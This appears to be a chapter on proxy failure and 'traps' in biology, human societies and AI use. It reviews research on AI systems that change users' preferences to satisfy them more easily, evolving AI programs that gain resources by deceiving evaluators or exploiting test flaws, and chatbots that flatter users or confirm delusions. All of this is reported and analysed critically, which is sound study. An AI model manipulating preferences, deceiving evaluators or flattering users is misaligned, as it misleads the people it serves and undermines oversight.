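In the models so far, people's real preferences stay fixed while the proxy drifts away from them. An AI system that talks with people every day might also change their preferences, and it could then succeed by making those preferences easier to satisfy. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the usual mathematical model of an AI agent so that each action can change both the state of the world and how the person judges it.

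In one example, Bob does not want an AI system to show him conspiracy theories. If it shows him some anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. The first exposure scores −100 by his original preferences, and each later one scores +100 by his new ones. A system that maximizes his satisfaction as he feels it at each moment will therefore convert him whenever it plans at least three steps ahead.

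Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a person who can have two sets of preferences and cannot return from the second to the first. A system that plans far enough ahead will change the person's preferences if it can eventually keep the changed person more satisfied, on average, than it could ever keep the original one, because a permanent gain outweighs any one-time loss. Planning over a shorter period does not solve the problem. A recommender that plans only a short way ahead shows people clickbait, because their loss of trust comes later.

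Counting a person's preferences at only one moment doesn't reliably solve the problem. Counting only the final ones makes it worse, since the system can then ignore how Bob felt before it converted him. Counting only the initial ones protects Bob if he starts out uninterested in conspiracies, but if he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the system will keep him one and pull him back if he begins to change his mind. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in".

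A system that follows a person's initial preferences can even end up destroying those preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, but he will hate it if he becomes one. A system that follows his initial ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, unhappy, for the rest of his life. The earlier example of the childless couple also raised the question of whether their wishes at thirty or at fifty should count, but nobody had set out to change those wishes.

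Choosing an ideal set of preferences, as Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition does, doesn't help either. Someone still has to decide which preferences are ideal, and pursuing them can still turn a person into someone who rejects them, as Derek's case shows. The most cautious of the eight standards that Carroll and colleagues compare allows the system to act only if every version of the person that could result would rate its conduct at least as good as inaction. Under this standard, the system may do nothing at all in Bob's case. The standard could also rule out a good education if the person's uneducated self would have disliked it.

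The examples are deliberately simple and assume that the designers know everyone's present and possible preferences. This assumption strengthens the negative result, because even complete knowledge would not settle whose judgment should count. The examples do not show how often real systems change people in this way, which only studies of their users can establish. Carroll and colleagues suggest extending the model to the shifting values of a whole society but leave that to others. In a society, there might also be few people left who remembered the old preferences well enough to defend them.

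### AI systems that design their successors

People may also stray from what they value when they select among AI systems. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Harris (2026) models a future in which AI programs design the next generation and people decide how much computing power each program's descendants receive. That share is the program's fitness, which is separate from its usefulness to people.

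Biological mutations are mostly small and random, whereas a program might design a successor that has almost nothing in common with it. Harris therefore replaces the usual model of mutation with an endlessly branching tree, on which no program ever recurs. A program's long-run success depends on the fitness of its whole line of descendants, not just its own. Without further assumptions, fitness need not improve, because every program might design a slightly less fit one until fitness reaches zero.

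It does improve if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance, η, of producing a "locked" copy that only ever copies itself. The locked copies preserve the fitness the population has already reached. Harris proves that almost all the programs then end up close to the highest fitness that any line of descent can reach.

For fitness to predict usefulness, the average usefulness of programs with a given fitness must also be bounded and change without jumps as fitness changes. Average usefulness across the population then settles at the level that goes with the highest fitness, which may be low. Suppose that people allocate computing power according to *a* in the planners' example, and that the usefulness of a program is √*a* + √*b*. All the conditions can hold, yet selection drives *a* to ten and usefulness to 3.16, the lowest value in the table. Fitness still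 predicts usefulness, but this is a benefit only if the fittest programs are also the useful ones. If a single bad program could cause unlimited harm, even this prediction fails, because a few such programs may remain when almost all the rest are fine.

Harris also considers programs that gain computing power partly by being capable and partly by deceiving the people who evaluate them. If the two contributions add together and evolve independently, selection maximizes both. Replacing human judgment with objective tests would remove the reward for fooling people. Programs could still exploit flaws in the tests, so people would be replacing one proxy with another.

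The model differs greatly from any real population of AI systems. Its programs do not communicate, form alliances, borrow code from each other or adjust to what people do. Some of these behaviors could worsen the outcome and others could improve it, so the theorems are most useful for showing which assumptions a claim of steady improvement depends on.

### Proxies that need not fail

Not every proxy is dangerous. People choose doctors by their qualifications and restaurants by their reviews, and mostly do better than they would by choosing at random. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pursuing a measure too far is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the difference depends on the tail of the distribution of discrepancies between the measure and the goal. Long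 tails, in which extreme discrepancies are relatively common, favor the strong form. This result is reassuring when a measure's errors are known to be modest, but extreme discrepancies can be hard to rule out because people have seen them least often.

Moderate pursuit can also be better than none. Marklund and colleagues prove that limiting an agent's capability by the right amount prevents catastrophe and still produces valuable outcomes, even with a flawed objective. Aouad and colleagues give a rough rule for how much optimization a given amount of feedback can support. In the planners' example, any stopping point between two and eight leaves people better off than they were, so the planners would not need to find the exact optimum. They might also cap the proxy at five, so that further units of *a* earn no credit. But five and ten units would then score the same, so the cap is safe only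 if the planners also avoid changes that earn no credit. Competition makes restraint harder, because a society whose rivals pursue the same proxy without limit may be unable to hold back alone, which would put it in a social trap as well.

All of these remedies require information from outside the proxy. Planners who see only *a* can tell when it reaches five, but they can't tell that five is the best place to stop, however often they review it. They would have to measure *b* or ask people how they are doing. Asking works as long as the system under review doesn't influence the answers. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell warn that a robot must not hinder people's ability to adjust its proxy. A system that changes people's preferences could hinder them without disobeying anyone. For example, if its operators ask Bob again after his conversion, he will say he wants more conspiracy theories.

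## Evidence from human societies

Researchers who look for traps in human history have to estimate how much harm a practice has done and whether people could have chosen something better, often from incomplete records. They have no formula for the true value of every outcome in a real society. In a model of a proxy, the modeler writes that formula down, so anyone can see when pursuing the proxy starts to do harm.

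### Fourteen candidate traps

Between 2020 and 2022, Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues tried to list the traps that face humanity as a whole. They first surveyed the staff of the Stockholm Resilience Centre about which processes drive the Anthropocene, the present period of heavy human influence on the planet. Twenty-eight people answered and named 61 processes. After four seminars on evolution, a focus group of ten people, who all co-wrote the eventual article, proposed traps in writing. Eight of them sorted the proposals at one workshop, and fourteen people, including some who had not proposed any traps, settled the final list at another.

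The group counted a candidate as a trap if it began by helping people, it harms well-being worldwide or may come to, and some mechanism makes it hard to escape. Fourteen candidates qualified. Three of the authors then judged how far each had progressed through four phases. In the first phase, initiation, people adopt a new technology, institution or practice. In the second, scaling, it spreads across the world and people come to depend on it. In the third, masking, its costs appear where or when those responsible do not notice them. In the fourth, trapping, changing course becomes very difficult and serious harm becomes more likely.

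| Trap | What goes wrong | Phase | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplification | Specialized production is vulnerable to shocks | 4 | Growing |
| Growth for growth | Institutions pursue growth at the cost of well-being | 4 | Growing |
| Overshoot | Material growth pushes the Earth past tipping points | 4 | Growing |
| Division | Global cooperation breaks down into conflict | 3–4 | Mixed |
| Contagion | Global connections spread disease and other shocks | 4 | Growing |
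| Infrastructure lock-in | Past investment keeps fossil fuels in use | 3–4 | Mixed |
| Chemical pollution | Lasting compounds harm people and ecosystems | 4 | Mixed |
| Existential technology | Arms races produce weapons of mass destruction | 4 | Mixed |
| Technological autonomy | Automated systems stop serving human needs | 2–3 | Growing |
| Misinformation | Digital media spread falsehoods | 3–4 | Growing |
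| Short-termism | People favor quick benefits over lasting ones | 4 | Growing |
| Overconsumption | Buyers live far from the damage that production does | 4 | Growing |
| Disconnection from nature | City dwellers do not see the decline of ecosystems they need | 3–4 | Growing |
| Loss of local ties | Online life replaces contact between neighbors | 2–3 | Growing |

The study names five trapping mechanisms. Constraints leave people without alternatives, or link practices so that people cannot change one without the other. A tipping point is a threshold past which a small reversal no longer restores the earlier state. Conflict traps parties that each do well locally but cannot agree on a change. Permanence means that people rarely lose a technology once it is invented. A scale mismatch means that the consequences of an action fall far away from the people who act, or much later.

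### Antibiotics

Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues use antibiotic resistance to illustrate the sequence of phases. Chemists discovered drugs that cured deadly infections, and hospitals and farms came to rely on them. When bacteria became resistant to one class of drug, chemists supplied another, so people assumed that some antibiotic would work. Meanwhile, resistant bacteria spread between countries, and poor monitoring hid the extent of the problem. In the last phase, some bacteria resist every available drug, and health systems have no substitute. The study cites an estimate of more than a million extra deaths from resistance.

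Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues prefer to think of traps such as drug resistance as trajectories that are hard to leave. Mathematical models usually represent a trap as a state that a system settles into, which doesn't fit resistance because each new drug leads to new resistance.

Whether the trajectory is an evolutionary trap depends on who is taking the drug. An antibiotic is the best option available to a patient with bacterial pneumonia, so a patient who takes one has not been misled. Most of the harm, a slight increase in resistance, falls on strangers, which makes this a social trap, and limits on use might help. A patient who demands an antibiotic for a cold is closer to the beetle on the bottle. Feverishness and a sore throat can accompany a bacterial infection, but a virus causes the cold, and the drug does nothing to it. A quick test for bacteria would help in this case.

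Hospitals are in a position more like that of the checkerspot butterflies at Schneider's Meadow. Surgeons were right to build their methods around antibiotics, just as the butterflies did better on plantain, but routine operations now depend on drugs that may stop working.

### How far to trust the ratings

The study's criteria do not include a misleading cue or a better option within reach. A government that keeps nuclear weapons because its rivals have them may fully understand the danger and still have no safer choice that it can make alone. The study therefore lists possible lock-ins, only some of which would also count as traps by the biologists' definition.

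The pursuit of economic growth is among the better candidates for such a trap, because governments use gross domestic product as a proxy for how well their people are doing. Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues plot income per person against life satisfaction across countries and find that satisfaction levels off as income rises, which they think could indicate "a relatively mild trap". This would match the flat top of the curve in the example of the planners and their two goods, where more of the proxy adds little, rather than the fall beyond it. To argue that growth does harm, they rely on other evidence, such as the human cost of financial crises and a recent rise in hunger.

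The ratings are expert judgment. The researchers consulted published data, but they chose the indicators, and nobody outside the group rated the traps. Staff at a sustainability institute may also notice environmental dangers more readily than others. The group did not rate practices that began well and stayed harmless, such as vaccination or piped water, so the study cannot show how often success turns into a trap. The main result is that 12 of the 14 traps could be in the trapping phase, but four of those might only have reached masking.

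The list includes AI as "technological autonomy", the risk that people come to rely on automated systems that do not serve their needs. The raters placed it between the scaling and masking stages, judged that it was growing, and named permanence as its trapping mechanism. They thought its effects were largely unknown and that signs of coming failures might be hidden. They also judged that it made eight of the other thirteen traps worse, tying it with division, short-termism and overconsumption for the highest count. Since the workshops ended in 2022, these ratings provide little evidence about how people use AI now.

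The same three authors judged all 182 possible effects of one trap on another. They report that 87 were not neutral, of which 83 were amplifying and 6 dampening, but 83 and 6 make 89. The error is small, and any correction leaves more than nine in ten of the 87 amplifying. It matters more that these are opinions about pairs of broad trends, which nobody has measured. The authors call the work a first step and invite others to scrutinize it. (They also propose five capacities that societies would need to escape.)

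### Maine's lobsters

*Creation of a Gilded Trap by the High Economic Value of the Maine Lobster Fishery* (Steneck et al., 2011) describes a fishery that almost everyone involved considered a success. Centuries of fishing had removed most of the large predatory fish from the Gulf of Maine, and lobsters flourished without them. Income from lobsters rose by nearly 400% after inflation from 1985 onward. Over about twenty years, the economic diversity of Maine's catch fell by almost 70%, until lobsters made up more than 80% of the catch's value.

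Steneck and colleagues call this dependence on lobster a gilded trap, in which the money to be made outweighs people's concern about the risks. The more money lobsters brought in, the more boats and towns depended on them, and the more it would have cost to diversify. The researchers could compare this fishery with the one in neighboring southern New England, where disease and warmer water had reduced lobster numbers by more than 70% and managers had proposed closing the fishery.

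Maine has not had such a collapse, but its catch has fallen. According to state figures, landings peaked at about 132 million pounds in 2016 and were down to about 86 million in 2024. Income from the catch was highest in 2021 because prices had risen. This is an example of masking by compensation, because anyone who judged the fishery by its income would have thought it was still improving when landings were already well down.

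The fishers may not have been mistaken. With the cod gone, lobster was the best thing to catch, and a crew that had turned to something else in 2011 would have given up ten good years. Like the butterflies' move to plantain, the choice was good while conditions lasted. The state as a whole had more reason than any one crew to pay for a fallback. Steneck and colleagues measured Maine's growing dependence on lobster, and that finding holds even if the lobsters never disappear.

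### Easter Island

For decades, Easter Island was the standard example of a society that destroyed itself. In the version Jared Diamond popularized in *Collapse* (2005), the islanders cut down their palm forest, partly to move their giant statues. The soil eroded, food ran short, war followed, and a population of perhaps 15,000 or more crashed before Europeans arrived in 1722. Ronald Wright, who coined the term "progress trap", told much the same story. In this account, the island had every element of a trap, including a cue, since chiefs competed for prestige by raising statues and kept doing so as the trees disappeared.

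In *Ancient Rapanui genomes reveal resilience and pre-European contact with the Americas* (2024), Moreno-Mayar, da Mota and colleagues tested whether the population crashed in the 1600s by sequencing the genomes of fifteen islanders who had lived between about 1670 and 1950. A crash would have left later islanders with few ancestors and noticeably less genetic variety. The researchers found no sign of such a loss. The genomes were consistent with a small population that grew steadily from its settlement until the 1860s, when Peruvian slave raiders carried off about a third of the islanders and smallpox killed many of those who remained.

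A second study published in 2024 supports the same conclusion. Dylan Davis and colleagues used satellite images to measure the rock gardens where islanders grew sweet potatoes, and found that they covered less than a fifth of the smallest earlier estimate. Gardens on that scale could have supported only a few thousand people, so the population may never have reached 15,000.

The islanders lost their forest, probably in part because introduced rats ate the palm nuts. Fifteen genomes also can't rule out a modest decline in population. But the central event of the story, a population crash that the islanders brought on themselves, seems not to have happened. For years, writers had presented the story as a warning to the whole planet, partly because its moral was so clear. Other collapse stories need similar testing before anyone uses them as evidence about civilizations in general.

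### Cultural drift

The economist Robin Hanson argues that humanity has disabled the process that used to correct its cultural mistakes, and he calls the result cultural drift. In *Our Big Oops*, he starts from the view that people succeeded by copying one another. Groups with useful customs grew and spread, while groups with harmful customs shrank or joined their neighbors, so natural selection improved customs much as it improves bodies.

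Hanson thinks this still works well for anything individuals can vary by themselves. A company can try a new way of keeping records, and others will copy it if it's profitable. He worries about norms that everyone in a culture has to share, such as those about marriage, schooling and law. One family can't test a different legal system, so such norms improve only if many cultures hold different ones and some cultures do better than others.

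In the interview *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, Hanson said that four things determine whether selection can keep shared norms suited to their surroundings. He thinks all four have worsened since 1700.

| | Around 1700 | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Variety among cultures | Hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures of about a thousand people each | One or two hundred national cultures, with elites who largely share a single one |
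| Strength of selection | War, famine and disease often finished off a culture that went wrong | Cultures are rich, healthy and at peace, and hardly ever die |
| Change in surroundings | The world doubled in size roughly every thousand years | The world economy doubles in less than twenty |
| Change in the norms themselves | People tried to live as their parents had | Activists and youth movements set out to change norms |

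The more cultures there are, the more likely it is that at least one already has the norms that will succeed in a changed world. To estimate this roughly, suppose each culture has an independent 1% chance of having them. The chance that at least one of *n* cultures does is then 1 − 0.99*ⁿ*, which is about 10% for ten cultures, 87% for two hundred and practically 100% for a hundred thousand. If no culture has the right norms, selection has nothing to favor, as with the checkerspots once every female preferred plantain. The calculation omits people's ability to design norms for changes they foresee.

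Hanson argues that when selection is weak, a culture can adopt harmful norms and suffer no obvious consequence for generations, and that fast change makes useful norms go out of date sooner. Deliberate reform could help if it aimed at the right problems, but he says the cues that youth movements respond to would have to correlate with what is failing in their society, and he thinks they mostly do not. People also copy those with high status, and he suspects that the markers of status are drifting too. He concludes that shared norms have probably long been getting worse at keeping societies going.

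Two of these steps concern cues, so the argument comes close to describing an evolutionary trap. If prestige used to go to people whose habits helped a group survive, and now goes to people whose habits don't, then imitators are following a cue that no longer predicts which habits help. But Hanson doesn't measure how well prestige predicted survival in 1700 or how well it does now, so this part of the argument is a conjecture.

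### Falling birth rates

Hanson's main evidence is low fertility. He also mentions mental illness, drug addiction, overregulation, and excessive spending on education and medicine, but with less confidence. These have many possible causes, and people disagree about whether some of them are problems.

The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* put the world's fertility rate at 2.25 births per woman, down from 3.31 in 1990. Replacement, the rate at which each generation is as large as the last, is about 2.1 in rich countries. *Humanity likely dips below replacement fertility for the first time* reports on an August 2026 paper by Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick, who estimate that the world has probably now fallen below replacement. They put the global replacement rate higher, at about 2.20, because more children die in poor countries. They expect the population to peak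 at about 9 billion around 2056, while the UN expects it to grow to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, according to IntelliNews' *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*.

Of the world's twenty largest economies, only Saudi Arabia has a fertility rate above the replacement level of about 2.1 children per woman, according to UN estimates for 2026 in MUFG's *Startling Math of TFR* (2026). The rate is 1.93 in India, 1.62 in the United States, 1.23 in Japan, 1.03 in China and 0.76 in South Korea. If South Korea's rate held, then without migration a hundred people of one generation would have about 36 children and 13 grandchildren. Global Issues' *Will Low Fertility Rates Return to the Replacement Level Any Time Soon?* (2025) notes that rates below replacement, particularly those that have dropped to 1.5 or less, have tended to stay low despite government incentives.

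Hanson expects the population to shrink, then the economy, then the rate of innovation. He also expects liberal attitudes to fade, because he thinks societies adopted them partly to keep up with innovative rivals. He thinks small religious groups with large families would then come to dominate the world, rather than humanity going extinct, just as he thinks Christians came to dominate the Roman Empire by doubling every twenty years for three centuries. The Amish, a traditionalist Christian group in North America, number about 400,000 and have doubled at that rate for more than a century. Hanson says the Haredim, strictly observant Jews, are now doubling at the same rate. In time, these groups would grow rich, merge into a new world culture and begin to drift in turn.

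At that rate there would be about 410 million Amish in 200 years and 13 billion in 300. The projection assumes that their children will keep having large families and staying in the community for ten or fifteen more doublings, and that the land and the surrounding economy can support them. The Roman comparison is also loose, because many early Christians were converts and the Amish convert hardly anyone.

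### Objections to cultural drift

Low fertility can have causes other than a failure of cultural selection. Parents may want fewer children when most children survive, when women can earn a living, and when education is long and expensive. Hanson's example of vanishing variety is the making of French peasants into a nation in the late 1800s, but French birth rates had started to fall about a century earlier, which his account doesn't easily explain. Falling variety may still have helped low fertility to spread, or kept alternatives from emerging. Birth rates alone aren't enough to distinguish between these accounts.

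Evidence also suggests that national values have been growing apart. In *World Value Drift*, Hanson discusses a study of forty questions that the World Values Survey asked 406,185 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. Differences between countries grew by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable, by 61% on euthanasia, and by 42% on the importance of obedience in children. Rich Western countries moved toward individual freedom, while opinion in Asia and Africa changed little.

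Hanson calls this mildly good news but thinks the variety is still far too small. He adds that elites everywhere are probably closer to the Western trend, and that the differences in values seem to have little to do with fertility. That last point also raises a problem for him. China and South Korea have lower birth rates than any Western country, so the norms on which the West has moved away from Asia can't be the main reason for low fertility in those two countries. Hanson would need to identify the shared norms that are responsible and show that they spread before births declined.

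Other critics ask who should worry about cultural drift. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* points out that if the Amish replaced today's liberal culture, selection would have done what Hanson says it no longer does. The things he fears losing, such as free inquiry, matter to people inside the present culture. A reply in the comments, apparently from Hanson, accepts this and says that people today have the same reason to prevent their culture's fall as Romans who loved theirs. On this reading, cultural drift threatens particular values, and whether low fertility is itself a failure depends on the standard one chooses.

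In *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, written after the interview, Ivan considers the predicted end of innovation the weakest part of Hanson's argument. Hanson relies on economic models in which fewer people produce fewer ideas, but Charles Jones, who built one of them, wrote that his results "are not a forecast". The anthropologist Robert Boyd thinks that universities and research institutions have made progress less dependent on population, and that 10 billion is a lot of people anyway, though he would worry at 100,000. Hanson answers that Boyd does not know the relevant economics. Ivan also doubts the prediction because a few unusual places, above all Britain before and during the Industrial Revolution, contributed far more to invention than expected from their populations.

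Machines could also replace the missing inventors. Hanson accepts this, but he doubted that cheap human-level AI would arrive in the 50 to 100 years before innovation slowed. Ivan called that pessimistic, and AI has advanced quickly since. In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, Hanson suggests that AI might also end the drift, because people who would never let markets shape marriage or childhood might let them shape the cultures of AI systems. He fears that people will prevent this by giving AIs the same protections as humans or making them conform to human culture. One commenter replied that the obvious adaptation for such an AI culture would be to cut humans out. The result would be like Bostrom's story of the outsourcers, in which the economy thrives but nobody is left to enjoy it.

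### Does variety help societies adapt?

Much of Hanson's case depends on a link between variety and adaptation, and a recent economic study is relevant to that link. In *Cultural Evolution*, Galor, Klemp and Wainstock (2026) start from cases where people's inherited customs no longer suit their circumstances because they have migrated or their society has changed. They argue that societies adjust in three ways: parents pass on customs adapted to the new conditions, groups borrow customs from one another, and people with better-suited customs become more numerous.

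Their theory predicts that societies whose ancestors lived in very different environments will have very different cultures. It also predicts that the diversity of prehistoric populations affected how well their descendants could adapt, and that descendants of more diverse populations will have more varied cultures today. They report that tests using folklore, music, pictures of common concepts, and surveys of norms and attitudes support these predictions.

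This gives Hanson some support, since it links diversity to the capacity to adapt. But the study concerns the diversity of ancient populations and measures cultural differences. It does not show a society failing because it had too little variety. Two of the three ways of adjusting also work without any culture dying. Parents can teach their children something new, and a country can copy its neighbor's pension system. If those routes are still effective, weaker selection between cultures matters less than Hanson thinks. Because borrowing requires other cultures to borrow from, this objection weakens his point about falling variety less than his point about weak selection.

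More variety can also be a disadvantage. *Paradox of diversity* describes how it creates new combinations but makes it harder for people to communicate and coordinate. Hanson concedes that splitting the world into small, insular cultures would greatly reduce innovation.

### What the record leaves out

The claim that selection once weeded out bad customs is hard to check, because cultures that disappeared early left few records. Historians know most about the peasant villages that lasted. A village may have survived because of its customs, or because an army took another road. To tell whether the customs helped, a historian would need to know how many villages with the same customs failed.

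The surviving evidence is uneven in other ways. Stone monuments outlast wooden houses, so a society that built statues and then stopped attracts more theories than one that shrank and merged with its neighbors. Victors also choose what to keep. The Christians who took over the Roman world copied some pagan books and let others rot, so later judgments of what Rome lost depend partly on which books they chose to save.

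Comparing regional histories can partly correct for this. Maine could learn from southern New England, and archaeologists can compare Easter Island with other Pacific islands. Humanity as a whole has no comparable civilization to learn from. Nautilus' *Evolution Led Humans Into a Trap* gives the example that we cannot look at Mars and learn from a civilization that ruined its atmosphere. The absence of any global collapse so far is also limited evidence that the risk is low. A collapse that left survivors would be in the record, but one that killed everyone would have left nobody to record it, so anyone alive to check would find no such extinction whether the risk had been high or low.

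Comparing countries today can't settle Hanson's prediction about innovation. South Korea's population could halve and its engineers would still have access to inventions from the rest of the world, so its experience would be weak evidence of what happens when every country's population shrinks at once.

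## Studies of AI systems in use

Historians are limited to the comparisons that happen to exist, but researchers who study AI can set up their own. They can give different chatbots to two groups of people, then ask the biologist's two questions about each group: what did people prefer, and how did they fare? Most studies so far cover a single activity, such as asking for advice or writing code, and none measures the course of a civilization. But they can show whether the features that attract people to an AI system still go along with what is good for them.

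### Chatbots that flatter

Sycophancy is an AI model's tendency to flatter its users or agree with them too readily. Experiments on it are the closest match so far to a severe trap.

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues first measured how common sycophancy is in AI models. Between March and August 2025 they tested eleven models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, and open models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen. When asked for personal advice, the models endorsed what the person had done about 50% more often than human advisers did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that every one of these writers was in the wrong, but the models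 sided with the writer 51% of the time on average.

Two experiments then tested how this affects people. In the first, 804 people imagined they had written one of four such posts and read a single reply. Half the replies excused the writer, as GPT-4o had done, and half agreed with the forum. In the second, 800 people talked with GPT-4o for eight rounds about a real conflict from their past. Hidden instructions made the model either flattering or critical.

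| Flattering model compared with critical one | Imagined dispute | Own dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |
| Rated quality of the advice | +9% | +9% |
| Willingness to use the model again | +13% | +13% |

In the notation used for animals, the flattering model had the higher *A*. It also had the lower *Q*, if what matters is mending a relationship after behaving badly. Participants called the flattering model "objective" and "fair" about as often as the critical one, so many of them seem not to have noticed the flattery. Agreement is normally a useful cue. A friend who knows both sides of a quarrel and thinks you were right gives you some reason to believe it. Agreement is much weaker evidence when it comes from a model that sides with half the people whom a whole forum considers wrong, though it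 looks the same to the user.

In the second experiment, Cheng and colleagues told the critical model to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", a harsher comparison than the table suggests. No participant talked to a balanced model, so some of the difference in both judgment and ratings could be a reaction to the harsh criticism. The conflicts were also deliberately ambiguous, and nobody heard the other side, so some people who came away feeling justified may have been right. The first experiment is better on this point because it used disputes that a forum had already judged, but they were not the participants' own disputes.

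In both experiments, people reported what they intended to do within minutes of finishing the conversation, and the researchers did not follow up to see who apologized. The results show harm to people's judgment and intentions, but any harm to their relationships is an inference. Each participant also used only one model, so the preference is a difference in ratings between groups rather than a choice between models.

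### Ratings of conversations that could mislead

Evidence from ordinary use suggests the same thing. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week of December 2025, about 60% of them with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The four researchers, two of whom work at Anthropic, used other Claude models to flag conversations that could lead a person to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that were not really their own, or act against their values. This standard is close to one based on reflective values.

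Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude confirmed delusions or made things up, occurred in 0.076% of conversations. In some of these, Claude told people over dozens of messages that strangers or government agencies really were persecuting them. The rate of moderate or severe cases was about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle and below 1% in those about software. The researchers consider 100 million conversations a day a conservative figure for a large chatbot, and at that volume 0.076% would be 76,000 conversations a day.

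Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three kinds of risk, conversations flagged as moderate or severe risk received a larger share of thumbs up than the average conversation.

The pattern changed when there were signs that the harm had happened. Some people had sent a message that Claude wrote for them, often to a partner or relative, and then came back upset because it did not sound like them. These conversations scored well below average. People who had adopted a false belief still gave above-average ratings, and most expressed no regret. Someone who sends a bad message soon gets an angry reply, while someone who believes in a conspiracy may never get a sign that anything is wrong. But part of this contrast comes from the method, because the researchers used regret as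 one sign of a harmful action.

Ratings from people who choose to click a button may not represent everyone else. They also don't show how the same people would have rated a more careful answer, so this evidence is weaker than an experiment. Flagged conversations became more common over the year, rising sharply around June 2025, and the researchers do not settle on a cause. Anthropic had recently released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but the people giving feedback may also have changed, or become more willing to confide in Claude.

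Developers adjust their models partly according to what users like. Cheng and colleagues warn that this could make models steadily more flattering, which would be a case of Goodhart's law. Sharma and colleagues tested one step in this process. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit replies that take over a user's judgment, generated 32 replies to each with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used a reward model to pick the best. This selection made harmful replies neither much more nor much less common, so this reward model neither reflected the users' apparent bias toward such replies nor corrected it.

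### AI companions as supernormal stimuli

A companion chatbot is always available and always seems interested, whereas a friend is sometimes busy, bored or annoyed. The chatbot may be a supernormal stimulus, offering the cues of friendship more strongly than a friend can. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites figures showing that users spend about four times as long with companion chatbots as with ChatGPT. In the Claude conversations, Sharma and colleagues found people who gave the chatbot a name and an anniversary date and told it that it understood them better than any human.

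None of this shows that people respond more strongly to a chatbot than they would to a friend. Testing that would require an experiment that offered them both. A lonely person with no friends nearby may also have no better option than a chatbot companion. If so, the companion is not a trap, however attached the person becomes.

AI companions can reduce loneliness in the short run. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) reports on people who talked to a chatbot every day for a week. They felt less lonely after each session than before it, and on most days less lonely than a control group. Loneliness also fell in the control group over the week, so only part of the improvement was due to the chatbot. The analysis left out anyone who missed a day. Participants had underestimated how much the chatbot would help.

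A week is too short to show whether the chatbot replaces other company. Fang and colleagues, from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, ran a four-week trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT (GPT-4o) for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics.

People spent the most time with the engaging voice, 6.2 minutes a day compared with 5.6 for the neutral voice and 4.4 for text. After adjusting for time spent, both voice groups ended up slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than the text group, which is evidence against the engaging voice being a severe trap. The difference in loneliness was only 0.03 or 0.04 points on a four-point scale, however, and the advantages of voice shrank or disappeared among those who used it longest. The text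 group also disclosed more about themselves than either voice group, which suggests that a more human-sounding machine does not always draw a stronger response.

People who used the chatbot for longer each day ended the month lonelier, socialized less and depended on it more than those who used it less, even after the researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start. But participants chose how long to talk, so the chatbot may have made them lonelier, or people whose month was going badly may have talked to it more. Across all the groups, loneliness and socializing fell slightly over the four weeks. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so the holidays or the time of year could have caused these changes.

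The trial therefore shows that a more attractive design led people to use a chatbot more, with a small benefit over text and no proven harm. Participants were not typical companion users, since more than 70% had never used a companion chatbot and, on average, participants stopped soon after the five minutes they had agreed to.

### More code, but less more software

People also rely on cues to judge work that they cannot inspect closely. In *Ignore the Writing*, Kostakos (2026) argues that reviewers of scientific papers have long treated clear prose as a sign of clear thinking and a long manuscript as a sign of months of effort. This did little harm while good writing was hard to produce. Now anyone can generate it in unlimited amounts, so Kostakos wants reviewers mostly to ignore the writing. Kostakos does not measure how well prose now predicts quality, but other researchers have measured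 something similar in software.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, from 2022 to 2026. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar one who had been active in the same week a year earlier. The tools came from three generations: autocomplete (such as the original GitHub Copilot), agents that write code alongside the developer (such as Claude Code), and agents that work alone (such as OpenAI's Codex). The table shows the combined effect of all three, with activity before adoption set to 1.

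| What is counted | Level after adoption |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 |

A manager who went by commits would report a gain of 180%, six times the gain in releases. The researchers explain the difference by bottlenecks, since people still have to check the code, combine it and decide what to publish. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces at one stage and the human effort at the next, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. In the simplest version of such a model, with equal weight on code *x* and human effort *h*, output is

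*y* = (½*x*⁻³ + ½*h*⁻³)^(−1/3).

When *x* and *h* both equal 1, output is 1. Doubling the code raises output by 21%, but an infinite amount of code raises it by only 26%, so any larger increase has to come from *h*.

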